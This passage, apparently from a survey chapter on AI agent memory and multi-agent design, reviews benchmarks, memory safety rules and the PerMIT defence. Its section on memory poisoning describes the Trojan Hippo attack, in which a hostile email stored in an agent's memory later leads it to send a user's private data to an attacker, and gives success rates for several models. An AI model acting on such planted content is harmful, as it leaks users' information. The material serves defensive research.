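MemoryAgentBench tests memory with questions but does not require the agent to act on the answers. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 701 tasks that require the agent to act on what it remembers. Each task consists of several subtasks in separate sessions, and later ones depend on earlier results. In one shopping task, the agent buys a television, then a soundbar, and then a wall mount that has to suit both. Other tasks involve planning a group trip that more travellers keep joining, searching the web under a growing list of conditions, or working through a chain of mathematical or physical results from a research paper. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) points out that the tasks make different demands on memory, such as preferences and constraints for travel planning and reusable procedures for formal reasoning.

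The table gives the share of tasks completed in full and the average time per subtask. All rows use the same small OpenAI model, which the paper calls both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1-mini.

| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Search | Maths | Physics | Average | Seconds per subtask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% | 16% | 74 |
| Letta (the current name of MemGPT) | 0% | 0% | 16% | 11% | 45% | 14% | 133 |
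| Mem0 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 18% | 25% | 13% | 115 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0% | 0% | 28% | 18% | 40% | 17% | 107 |
| Embedding search | 0% | 0% | 23% | 25% | 50% | 20% | 107 |
| Graph search (GraphRAG) | 0% | 0% | 4% | 23% | 60% | 17% | 90 |

The average counts all five columns equally, although the physics column has only 20 problems. Solving one more of them raises the average by one percentage point, so the order of the averages means little. The difference is clearer for the web searches, whose logs run to more than 120,000 tokens. Mem0 or a plain search raised success there from 6% to at least 23%.

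No method completed a single trip in travel planning, but the methods differed in the share of individual constraints they satisfied. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which He and colleagues tested as a stronger model, satisfied 89% with the full history in its prompt, 42% with embedding search and 15% with Letta. None of these tests used the strongest models of autumn 2026, so the absolute success rates are probably out of date. The comparison between memory designs may hold for longer, since the broad pattern was similar with both models.

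### When a simple method does as well

Keeping the full history in the prompt has one clear advantage: no record can be missed during retrieval. In the shopping task, the agent with keyword search retrieved the rules for matching products but not the record of which soundbar it had bought. It chose a low-profile mount, which the rules excluded for a compact soundbar. The agent with the full history bought the right mount. He et al. suggest two general reasons for such results. Memory systems return shortened and reordered fragments that may be harder for a model to reason over, and developers have not trained the models to query these systems or use the results.

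MemGPT, which manages an agent's memory, helped in one travel task and hurt in another. In the first, the agent had to find a breakfast priced within 10% of another traveller's $48 lunch. MemGPT supplied a summary of about 3,000 characters that included the lunch price, and the agent chose a $45 breakfast. An agent given the full history, where the same price was buried in 20,000 characters, chose a $19 breakfast. In the second task, MemGPT lost the trip's date and starting city, and the agent searched for flights from the wrong city in the wrong year.

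Better retrieval would solve only part of this, because the model also has to get better at using what is in its prompt. He et al. gave the agent the correct results of all earlier subtasks and short notes on how to proceed, which is close to a perfect memory. Success rose from 26% to 42% in maths, but only from 1% to less than 3% in shopping and from 0% to 5% in travel. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* reached a similar conclusion from one set of probes. A Qwen model scored at most about 18% with either the full conversation or any of the memory systems, whereas GPT-5.4 Nano scored 57% with just the full conversation in its prompt.

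An agent with no memory sometimes does as well as one that searches its past attempts by keyword. In Huang and colleagues' household tasks, Qwen3-32B succeeded 22.4% of the time without memory and 21.6% with keyword search. It did best, at 32.1%, when the system had distilled past attempts into short strategies. Retrieving five strategies instead of one lowered its success rate by about seven percentage points. On LoCoMo, by contrast, every method they tried did better with 20 retrieved entries than with one.

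Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the answer is. In a recall test, it is in the retrieved text, so the model loses little by attending to that text. In a household task, the model needs to attend to the current room and the list of possible actions, and retrieving old logs draws attention away from them. They measured attention in one model, Qwen3-8B, with one search method, and found a shift towards the retrieved text on both benchmarks. For the booking assistant, this suggests retrieving widely when Lena asks what happened in March and sparingly when the assistant is about to press "pay".

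Memory systems help most clearly when the history is long and the model handles long prompts badly, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline. *SimpleMem* (2026) reports 76.9% on LongMemEval-S for its own system, against 39.6% when the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, is given the full history. *MemFit* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini and reports 64.6% for its own system, 61.0% for plain retrieval, 56.8% for the full history and 53.6% for Mem0. Plain retrieval therefore beat Mem0. The full history scored 17 points higher in *MemFit* than in *SimpleMem*, so a claim to outperform "full context" means little unless the paper states the model and the prompt.

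### What memory saves and what it costs

The strongest argument for retrieval is often that it uses fewer tokens. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering*, Terranova, Ross and Birch (2025) measured both tokens and accuracy on LoCoMo. With GPT-4o mini, the full conversation took about 23,100 tokens per question, A-Mem 3,500 and plain embedding search 650. Both retrieval methods kept most of the answer quality and in places improved it. On questions that combine several pieces of information, plain search scored 31.8 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 19.9 for the full conversation. On open-domain questions, the full conversation scored higher, at 55.9 compared with 49.4. The model correctly declined to answer 84% of unanswerable questions with plain search and 53% with the full conversation.

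A-Mem did worse than plain search in all five categories while using more than five times as many tokens. Terranova and colleagues then added a few worked examples to plain search, with the model's comments on its earlier mistakes, which raised the score on combined questions to 40.7 using 970 tokens. The transcripts of real meetings were shorter, at around 13,000 tokens, and GPT-4o mini did best on them when given the whole transcript.

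These token counts cover only answering the question. They exclude building and maintaining the store, for which few developers publish figures. Only 21% of the systems in Huang and colleagues' survey reported any measure of efficiency. Although the token counts favor memory systems, subtasks in MemoryArena took longer with every memory system in the table than with the full history in the prompt.

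Before buying or building a memory system, designers should therefore run their own tasks on the same model with three simple alternatives: no memory, the full history, and keyword search. They should measure completed tasks, tokens and delay, including the time spent writing to the store. They should repeat the test with a history as long as the one the agent will have after a year, because the ranking can change. When Huang and colleagues extended the history to 262,000 tokens, keyword and embedding search still took less than 10 seconds per question. The graph and the full history took between 60 and 75 seconds, and a method that bundles experience into skills went from about 1 second to 98.

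## Keeping stored information from causing unsafe actions

A memory system can pass every recall test and still lead an agent to do harm. Recall tests check whether the agent finds the right entry, but not whether the entry is still true, whether it applies to the task, or whether its author had any right to influence the agent. Drawing partly on a 2025 study by Xiong and colleagues, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that memory can become "silently authoritative" when an agent stores something from a passing exchange and later treats it as established knowledge. A mistake that would have been temporary can then persist.

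### How stored information goes wrong

An outdated record can lead an agent to take an action that is no longer right. Suppose Lena changes the trip's destination from Vienna to Graz. The assistant updates the destination but still books a transfer from Vienna airport, because it stored the transfer as a separate entry. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark called MEME, on which memory systems scored 3% on tasks where a change had to carry over to dependent entries. Retrieving the new information isn't always enough. In another study they cite, agents went against users' earlier corrections most of the time, even when they had recalled those corrections.

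A stored mistake tends to return whenever a similar case comes up. If the assistant once wrongly concluded that a hotel had no step-free rooms, and saved only the conclusion, it will keep avoiding that hotel. In an experiment described by Ding and colleagues, an agent did worse with a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but dropped its source than with an empty memory, because it could no longer correct itself. Saving the source before the conclusion fixed this. Tallam's small experiment shows a related effect in an agent whose self-description was restored while its memories remained. The judge rated how well each agent's answers matched its current description, and the restored agent scored 3.6, against 7.0 for the untouched one. These results show how stored errors persist, but not how often this happens in deployed agents.

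When a summary loses a safety condition, the agent typically follows that condition early in a job and breaks it later. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) gives the example of an agent that forgets a user's medical allergy. It recommends "pinning" safety instructions so that the harness never removes them when it shortens the context. Pinning protects only what someone thought to pin, and Tomas's passing remark about his wheelchair might not have been pinned.

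An agent can also use correct information for the wrong person or task. The assistant might mention Tomas's wheelchair in an email to the whole team, or apply his room requirements to everybody. People can't easily prevent this if they don't know what the agent has stored. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 entries from real persistent memories, which found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's authorisation.

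An agent that stores hostile content as fact may act on it long after reading it, even though nobody requested the action. Failed deletion is easier to recognise, because the agent brings up something a user told it to forget. One cause is that many vector databases, which store the embeddings used for search, at first only mark an entry as deleted and remove it later in a resource-intensive clean-up, as Wibowo and Polyzos point out. Another is that the agent has already copied the information into a summary or a saved script.

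### Six questions about each stored item

Ding and colleagues propose asking six questions about anything an agent stores. The table shows how they apply to Tomas's message of 5 March, supposing he had also said that the assistant may tell hotels about his needs.

| Property | Question | Answer for Tomas's record |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who or what permits this item to influence an action? | Tomas, who allowed the assistant to tell hotels |
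| Scope | For which people, tasks, tools and times may the agent use it? | Tomas's own accommodation |
| Mutability | Can it change, expire or be locked? | Only Tomas can change it, and it does not fade with age |
| Provenance | Where did it come from, when, and what has happened to it since? | His chat message, shortened by a model the same day |
| Recoverability | Can the system find and repair what it has influenced? | Yes, through links to each booking that relied on it |
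| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | A policy, since it is a condition on every room for him |

They write a stored item as a record with eight fields:

s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩

Here v is the content ("needs step-free rooms") and τ is a time stamp. The six fields between v and τ hold the answers to the questions in the table, in the same order. Most memory systems explicitly represent only v, and no later step can reliably reconstruct the other fields.

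The answer to the last question determines how strict to be about the others. A wrong note about a hotel's breakfast does little harm, but a faulty payment script can do a lot, so the script needs clearer permission, a better-documented origin and a way to undo its effects.

### Five rules, applied to one record

An agent changes its records as it shortens, merges and copies them. Ding and colleagues define five invariants, which are rules that should hold through all these changes:

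- Authority monotonicity: an entry may influence an action only while a current permission covers it, and that permission must never widen silently.
- Scope non-expansion: no change may silently extend an entry to new people, tasks or uses.
- Provenance preservation: a shortened entry must keep enough of its history for someone to check and correct it.
- Deletion propagation: deleting an entry must also reach every copy and every entry derived from it.
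- Rollback traceability: each action must carry a link to the entries that justified it.

The first rule applies to Tomas's record as soon as it arrives. The harness puts the record in a holding area, confirms that the message came from Tomas's own account, and only then adds it to the live memory. The next risk comes a week later, when a model condenses the team's notes. "The team needs step-free rooms" would break the scope rule by extending one person's need to nine people. "Tomas needs step-free rooms (his message, 5 March)" is almost as short and keeps the scope and the source.

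In April the assistant books Tomas a room in Vienna, tells the hotel what he needs, and saves a link from the booking to the record. When a colleague then asks which travellers have a disability, the assistant should leave the record out of the prompt, because the question isn't about Tomas's accommodation. A travel site can report its own prices but has no authority over Tomas's needs, so if a message from the site claims that he no longer needs a step-free room, the assistant should not change the record.

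Tomas leaves the team in June and asks the assistant to delete the information. The harness marks the original as deleted and follows its links to the summary, the embeddings, any cached prompts and a saved script that ticks "step-free" on his bookings. The booking link also shows that the hotel has the information. The assistant can ask the hotel to erase it but can't do so itself. (Erasure from action records raises separate legal questions.)

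The deletion works only if the earlier steps preserved the sources. If the March summary had dropped Tomas's name and the date, the harness could not reliably find it. Lowering the rank of old entries, a common way to make an agent "forget", doesn't meet the rule, since a suitable query can still retrieve them. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which indirect questions, or questions that used another name, retrieved supposedly forgotten information. They also report that OpenAI's documentation for ChatGPT describes deletion from saved memories, chat history, files and connected apps as separate operations, so one request may not be enough.

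### How often poisoned memory succeeds

Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile text into an agent's memory so that it affects a later action. The Trojan Hippo benchmark tests this with an email assistant. The agent reads a hostile message in one session, and its memory system stores the content. After some unrelated sessions, the user raises a sensitive topic, such as health or finance. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the user's information to the attacker.

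*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) summarises the benchmark's original results. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in up to 85–100% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini. The success rate did not fall even after 100 harmless sessions between the hostile message and the sensitive request.

Jiang and colleagues ran the benchmark on more models and compared existing defences with their own system, PerMIT. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in some of these set-ups, each with 20 test cases.

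| Memory and defence | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts kept in the prompt, no defence | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mem0, no defence | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Search over stored text, no defence | 0 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Search, with a model checking each retrieved entry | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recent history in the prompt, no defence | 0 | 25 | 80 | 20 |
| PerMIT, with every request approved | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
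| PerMIT, with the model checking its own requests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Kimi K2.5, no attacks succeeded when the memory was Mem0, but 80% succeeded when it was a simple search. The zero success rates against Claude Sonnet 4.6 are encouraging but limited evidence, because zero successes in 20 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. An attacker who adapts to a particular system may also do better than a fixed set of messages.

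Some defences stopped attacks by making the agent much less useful. One policy blocked all outgoing messages from any session in which the agent had read untrusted material, so a booking assistant could read a hotel's email but not answer it. Jiang and colleagues measured usefulness on seven kinds of harmless task and combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which falls to zero if any one score is zero. With this policy, the combined score was zero for every model and memory type they tested.

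Even so, GLM-5 sent information to the attacker in two of 20 cases with this policy and a list of facts in the prompt, and in another two with Mem0. Jiang and colleagues traced the failures to the benchmark's code. When the agent searched its email, one component recorded that the session was no longer trustworthy, but the check on outgoing messages read a different component, so the software did not enforce the rule, which was itself sound. The logs don't show whether poisoned memories triggered these four messages.

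### Checks, labels and expiry dates

A bad entry is easiest to stop before it reaches the live memory. Of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey, 87 deal with validation, and most of those only filter entries at retrieval. A check before writing can confirm who supplied the information and whether they had permission, but it can't always establish whether the information is true. For example, a hotel's own website may give the wrong check-in time.

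Every memory entry needs a source label. The harness should assign it based on the channel the text came through, because a model that judges trustworthiness from wording can be fooled. The label also has to be kept when text is summarised. If the assistant summarises a stranger's email and saves the result as its own note, the stranger's claims appear to come from the assistant. To be safe, a summary should get the trust level of its least trusted source.

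Trust also depends on the purpose. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an agent can trust a weather tool to report the temperature but not to write a lasting instruction.

Expiry dates suit information that predictably goes out of date, such as a price or a permission for one trip, but not Tomas's need for a step-free room. For permissions, a time limit may not restrict a fast agent enough, since the agent can make many bookings in an hour. Ding and colleagues cite a formal result that limits the number of operations instead. For example, Lena could permit four hotel bookings, and the harness would count them. The harness should check the permission again just before each booking, since Lena may have withdrawn it after the assistant made its plan.

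### PerMIT's protected and quarantined models

PerMIT keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. This protected model plans the work and chooses the tools. A second, quarantined model can read untrusted memory but can't use tools. The harness passes information between them.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants to send someone a dentist's phone number. For the booking assistant, the same steps would be:

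1. In one session, Lena asks for hotels in Vienna. The assistant searches the web, and one of the pages contains an instruction planted by an attacker.
2. The harness stores all the pages as untrusted. It tells the protected model only that the search has finished.
3. In a later session, Lena types Tomas's email address and asks the assistant to send him the hotel's phone number.
4. The protected model requests the number from memory. The quarantined model searches the stored pages, and the protected model receives a handle, which is a reference that reveals nothing about the text behind it. It would receive the same handle if the search had found nothing.
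5. The protected model calls the email tool with Tomas's address and the handle.
6. The harness stops at a confirmation gate and displays the exact text behind the handle, its source and Lena's request.
7. If the text is the planted instruction, the reviewer rejects it and no email goes out. If it is the phone number, the reviewer accepts it. The harness then sends the email and saves a new copy of the number, labelled as confirmed for the email tool.

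Tomas's address needs no confirmation because Lena typed it. The reviewer at the gate can be a person, a language model or both.

The system's developers proved two properties of this design. The first, Action Integrity, says that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user confirmed exactly, for that tool. The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same typed inputs, the same trusted starting state and the same random choices, but different untrusted content:

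DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

DT is the complete transcript of what the harness displayed and what the reviewer decided. Beh is everything the protected model did, including tool calls and replies. Two runs with the same DT have the same Beh, so an attacker can change the agent's behaviour only by changing something that appears in the transcript.

Both proofs assume that the harness labels each text by its real source, never alters stored entries and displays them faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that an approval is sound, meaning that the user intends that exact value for that tool. The Lean 4 proof checker has verified the core of the design for a single user, but not the parts that share approvals between users. It can't show that a company's software matches the mathematical model, so it would miss a fault like the failed email check in the benchmark.

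The row of zeros in the test results is hard to interpret because at most 10% of attacks succeeded even when the gate approved every request. This left the reviewer few attacks to stop, and none for two of the four models. The PerMIT test also differed from the tests of the other memory systems, because it placed the hostile text directly in the store and then tried to pass it to the email tool.

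A simpler defence, in which a model checked each retrieved entry and discarded suspicious ones, stopped attacks nearly as well as PerMIT, letting through at most one in 20. With GPT-5.4 and a search-based memory, it scored 91 for usefulness, compared with 79 for PerMIT when the model checked its own requests. PerMIT scored higher on usefulness with the other three models. PerMIT's main advantage is that its guarantee covers every route through the interface, whereas a content check has to recognise each attack.

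### When a person approves a false value

If one of the stored pages gives a false bank account number for the hotel and Lena approves that number for the payment tool, PerMIT will treat it as trusted, and nothing in the proofs will prevent the payment. This is because "trusted" refers to where a value came from and who authorised it.

The harness also keeps the confirmed copy, so the assistant can use the same account number with the payment tool again without asking. The approval isn't tied to the amount, trip or date, so in September the assistant could pay a larger sum to the same account for another booking. It could also combine two values that Lena approved separately, although nobody has reviewed the combination. Deleting the confirmed copy stops this reuse but doesn't recover money already paid. Approvals that expire are only a proposed extension.

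Any approval also lets the protected model read the text. In the basic design, the model could then pass it to a less sensitive tool, such as a web search. Lena might approve a passport number for a booking form without expecting it to appear in a search query, so PerMIT offers an optional stricter check for such tools.

People are likely to make mistakes at the gate. Kasneci and Kasneci cite studies in which users often accepted incorrect recommendations from AI systems, and explanations did not reliably help. In PerMIT's harmless test tasks, the gate opened about once per task. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how long people would take to answer or how carefully they would read, but someone who sees a hundred legitimate requests may stop checking. Language models used as reviewers also reject legitimate requests. The models in the table rejected 9–14% of these when checking their own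 requests, and one small external reviewer rejected 32% with Kimi K2.5.

It makes sense to save human attention for the requests that matter most. Kasneci and Kasneci would let the system carry out low-risk actions automatically, ask a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and require an independent check for high-risk ones. To check the bank account independently, Lena could call the hotel on a number she already has. Displaying the account number more clearly would not help, because she can't tell by looking at it whether it is right.

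PerMIT can also pool approvals from many users, so that one person's mistake matters less. In one example, an entry needs ten approvals, and the attacker controls at most two reviewers. If each honest reviewer independently catches a false entry 60% of the time, the chance that eight miss it is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. A false entry can also be accepted through the panel that settles disputes, which raises the upper limit to about 0.9% per attempt. In simulations, the risk rose when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, so ten copies of one language model may offer much less protection than calculated.

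### Undoing what a bad entry caused

Lena might discover the false bank account after the assistant has copied it into a supplier list and used it for two payments. Correcting the original entry would not correct the list or reverse the payments. Ding and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rollback: restoring stored information, ending a partly completed job, and reversing an effect outside the system. Their survey includes 27 works on rollback, counting all three kinds together, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost.

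For stored information, the harness can follow the links from the bad entry to everything derived from it. One method that Ding and colleagues describe first withdraws all the derived entries, then restores only those that pass a new check. This prevents the agent from using the supplier list during the repair. Tallam found that an error shapes more entries the longer it stays in place, which is a reason to follow the links that far.

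Effects outside the system often need a compensating action, such as a refund request, but for some effects no such action exists. The harness can at least list the affected payments if it saved the links when the assistant made the payments.

Restoring a snapshot can cause new harm. Suppose the assistant pays for a hotel on Wednesday, and on Thursday an engineer restores its memory to Tuesday's state. The assistant no longer has a record of the payment, so it pays again. Ding and colleagues warn that a restored agent may also use a one-time permission a second time. Their survey suggests keeping a permanent record of irreversible actions and returning the recorded result when the agent attempts one again. The harness should identify each action by its purpose, such as "room for Tomas, 14 April", because a model seldom words the same request the same way twice.

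Tuesday's snapshot may still contain information that Tomas deleted on Wednesday, or a permission that Lena cancelled that afternoon. The engineer should reapply the deletion and the cancellation before the assistant starts work again.

### The AOEP-v0 pilot

Few tests cover any of this, so Ding and colleagues designed one, the Always-On Evaluation Protocol (AOEP-v0). It sends a memory system a series of events, such as a restart, a conflicting update, a deletion request or a cancelled permission, and then uses neutral questions to check what state the system has kept. It calculates the score with fixed rules rather than a language model judge.

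The protocol has two main scores. One counts the duties a system fulfilled, such as recording a deletion, reporting the current permission or pointing out a conflict between two users. The other is based on checks for leaks, such as whether deleted information remained visible. Combining them into a single score would be misleading, because a system that stores nothing can't leak anything.

The pilot ran seven systems through nine patterns of events. The five ordinary memory systems all used the small open model Qwen2.5-7B.

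| System | Duties fulfilled (of 15) | Leak checks passed (of 41) | All checks passed (of 92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 | 92 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 | 77 |
| Recent events, all events, or embedding search (same score for each) | 7 | 40 | 83 |
| Extracted facts, in the style of Mem0 | 4 | 38 | 77 |
| The Mem0 software package | 3 | 36 | 73 |

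On the combined count, agents with no memory did better than those using the Mem0 package. The three systems that stored the original text all got the same score, though they retrieved it differently. They could usually infer from the text that a user had deleted something, but failed when they had to maintain separate state, such as a counter that goes up whenever a permission changes. Extracting short facts instead of keeping the full text led to worse results because it discarded details.

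The gap persisted in further checks. With all the events in the prompt, four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters fulfilled four to seven duties. Five runs with random variation averaged 6.6 duties. In three longer scenarios based on realistic tasks, the reference program fulfilled all nine duties and the systems that stored the original text fulfilled four.

These results are weak evidence about memory products. Ding and colleagues wrote the rules, the events and the reference program, so the reference program's perfect score shows only that a system can satisfy the rules. The other systems had nowhere to store some of the required information, so part of the gap in scores was unavoidable. The pilot used one local configuration of Mem0 and no frontier model, and a stronger model might infer more from the full text. Ding and colleagues also identify a missing experiment, which would add a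 permission counter, a list of deletions and source labels to a fact-extracting system and run the same events again. A large improvement would mean that such systems merely lack a few fields, while a small one would suggest that extraction itself destroys information the agent needs to act safely.

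## Dividing work and permissions among agents

The booking assistant could handle a whole trip alone, searching for hotels, choosing one, paying, and checking that the reservation exists. Lena could also give these jobs to separate agents. A single agent has everything it has read in one context, whereas each agent in a group has only part of the information. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a group can therefore fail in ways its members don't when they work alone, and that a new model version in any agent is a reason to test again. However, several agents can work at once, and none needs access to everything.

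Adding agents usually increases token use, so it makes sense to start with one agent and add others only for a reason the team can test.

### Four arrangements

Most multi-agent systems use one of four arrangements, or a mixture of them.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who sees what | Where an error travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator with workers | The coordinator assigns the subtasks and combines the results | Each worker sees its subtask, and the coordinator sees what the workers return | A worker's error stops at the coordinator if the coordinator catches it. The coordinator's own error reaches every worker |
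| Fixed sequence | The designer sets the order, and each agent decides its own step | Each agent sees what the previous one passed on | Forward, into every later step |
| Peers | The group, by discussion or vote | Everyone sees everyone's messages | Sideways, when agents adopt each other's wrong answers |
| Proposer with reviewer | The reviewer accepts or rejects | The reviewer sees the proposal and perhaps evidence of its own | Past the reviewer, if both make the same mistake |

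In 2023 MetaGPT ran a fixed sequence of roles modelled on a software company, and AutoGen let developers program conversations among agents, tools and people. Both systems are now historical, but their ways of organizing agents are still used. Magentic-One, a 2024 Microsoft system that Zhu and Cai describe, has a coordinator that directs separate agents for web pages, files, code and the command line.

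Agents that discuss a problem as peers can drift away from it, even though several of them look at every answer. Zhu and Cai cite a peer-reviewed study of such debates, which found that the agents tended to drift over time and that common causes were lack of progress, poor feedback and unclear messages. How the agents share information and hand over tasks matters in all four arrangements, as does the amount of computing each one uses.

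### One agent against several on the same budget

A group of agents usually generates more text than a single agent, and models often answer better when they can reason for longer, so a fair test has to give both the same token budget. Tran and Kiela (2026) did this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by fixing the number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. They tested four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. A single agent received the whole budget. Five kinds of group divided it among their members, including a planner with workers in sequence, a pair of debaters, and a set of specialists with roles such as "skeptic".

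With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average, the debating agents 38.0% and the agents working in sequence 37.6%. With only 100 tokens, the debating agents scored 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because the models produced no useful reasoning with so few tokens. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

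Some groups of agents did score higher than a single agent. With a 500-token budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.0% on one set of questions as a sequence of agents and 60.0% as a single agent. But Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's budget setting doesn't control its reasoning precisely. A single call produced much less visible reasoning than the budget allowed, while several calls together produced more. Part of the group's lead may therefore have come from extra reasoning.

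They also offer a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that agents in a group write on the basis of C. By a theorem called the data processing inequality,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages written from C can't reveal more about the answer than C does. An ideal single agent could always write the same messages to itself and reach the same conclusion, so it can't do worse than the group.

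Real models fall short of this ideal because they use long or noisy contexts badly. Such a model effectively reads a degraded version of C, and the theorem doesn't show whether that version is better or worse than a good set of messages. A group can outperform a single agent if its messages filter out the noise. The argument also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C. An agent that phones the hotel, or reads a sensor that the others can't, adds information that the single agent never had.

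### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents on six sets of tasks that require many steps and feedback from an environment, unlike question answering, which involves no tools and changes nothing in the world. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements, 260 combinations in all, with the same tools, prompts and maximum number of iterations. The table gives average success rates for five of the six sets and four of the arrangements. Three of the figures for separate workers are calculated from the relative changes Kim and colleagues report.

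| Task | One agent | Separate workers, results joined | Coordinator with workers | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Workplace tasks with 16 tools | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

On the sixth set, which consisted of command-line tasks, one agent scored 34%, separate workers 35%, and a coordinator with workers 28%. The bug-fixing and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each combination, so differences of a few points there mean little. The differences in the finance and Minecraft results are too large to be noise.

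The logs show that dividing the work helped when agents could work independently and hindered them when it added unnecessary steps. To assess a company, one worker can read the news, another its official filings and a third its operations, and none has to wait for the others. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and covered them less thoroughly. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks and crafted the wall. The group assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the third agent was necessary, and the messages between agents used up tokens they needed for planning.

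Lena's team can easily divide a comparison of hotels in Vienna, Graz and Lyon into three searches. Rebooking after a train cancellation is harder to divide, because the choice of hotel depends on the new arrival time, which depends on which train still has seats. Splitting that job among three agents would mostly add messages between them.

Extra agents also tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded in more than about 45% of cases, because there was less to gain and the coordination overhead remained. The workplace tasks were an exception, with peer agents improving slightly on a 63% baseline. The statistical model behind the threshold explained 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5, have since been surpassed.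 Newer models will exceed 45% on their own more often, which weakens the case for adding agents purely to get better answers.

Kim and colleagues used the tokens in the logs to estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. They report this as error "amplification" of 17.2 times for separate workers and 4.4 times for a coordinator with workers. But the groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. Amplification also had no significant effect on success once Kim and colleagues had accounted for the other measures of coordination. A coordinator that checks results probably helps, since the separate workers' results were joined without comparison, but the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 doesn't show that it prevents three-quarters of the mistakes.

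The number of agents matters as well as their arrangement. In the web development tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use rose with every agent added. These figures do not measure how well the finished websites worked.

### Splitting planning, execution and memory

Another way to divide work is by stage. One agent plans, another calls the tools, and a third manages memory, so that error messages and raw tool output don't crowd the planner's context. In *Decoupling Reasoning from Action*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Sompalle (2026) compared this three-way split with a single agent and with a partial split, in which a planner and an executor shared one memory. All three setups used GPT-4o on the same 15 tasks, with 6 to 25 distractors that added irrelevant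 material.

| Arrangement | Time with 6 distractors | Time with 25 distractors | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71 s | 231 s | 3.24× |
| Planner and executor with shared memory | 108 s | 244 s | 2.26× |
| Separate planner, executor and memory | 189 s | 260 s | 1.38× |

Every arrangement completed all its tasks. With few distractors, the single agent scored higher than the full split on all five quality measures. It led by 8.08 to 7.12 out of 10 for filling in tool parameters correctly, but its lead in planning, 4.77 to 4.63, is too small to establish with 15 tasks. Sompalle suggests that the model benefited from seeing its own earlier tool calls.

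Sompalle concludes that separate roles work better when there are many distractors. The full split slowed down much less as distractors were added, but it was still the slowest arrangement at the highest load. If the trends continue, it would become faster than the single agent somewhere beyond 25 distractors, a range nobody tested. The partial split did not come first on any quality measure, and Sompalle advises against it. The test used one older model and one run per setting, so it can't settle whether that advice holds in general, but it is a good reason to measure before splitting an agent whose parts need the same information.

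### How groups of agents fail

Success rates don't show what went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, read logs from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. They built the list from 150 runs and then applied it to more than 1,600. Their annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The types fall into three groups:

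- Specification failures come from how the designers set up the system. An agent ignores its instructions, repeats a finished step, or doesn't recognise when to stop.
- Misalignment occurs between agents. The hotel agent guesses the arrival date instead of asking the train agent, or leaves out of its report that the lift is broken.
- Verification failures occur at the end. The system stops too early, or its check is missing or too shallow.

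Many of the systems had an agent to verify the result, but it often made only superficial checks, such as whether a program compiled. In one system, clearer role instructions raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points and a redesigned workflow raised it by 15.6, with the same underlying model, so some of the failures came from the system's design. Several of the frameworks date from 2023, so the types of failure are likely to remain useful for longer than their reported frequencies.

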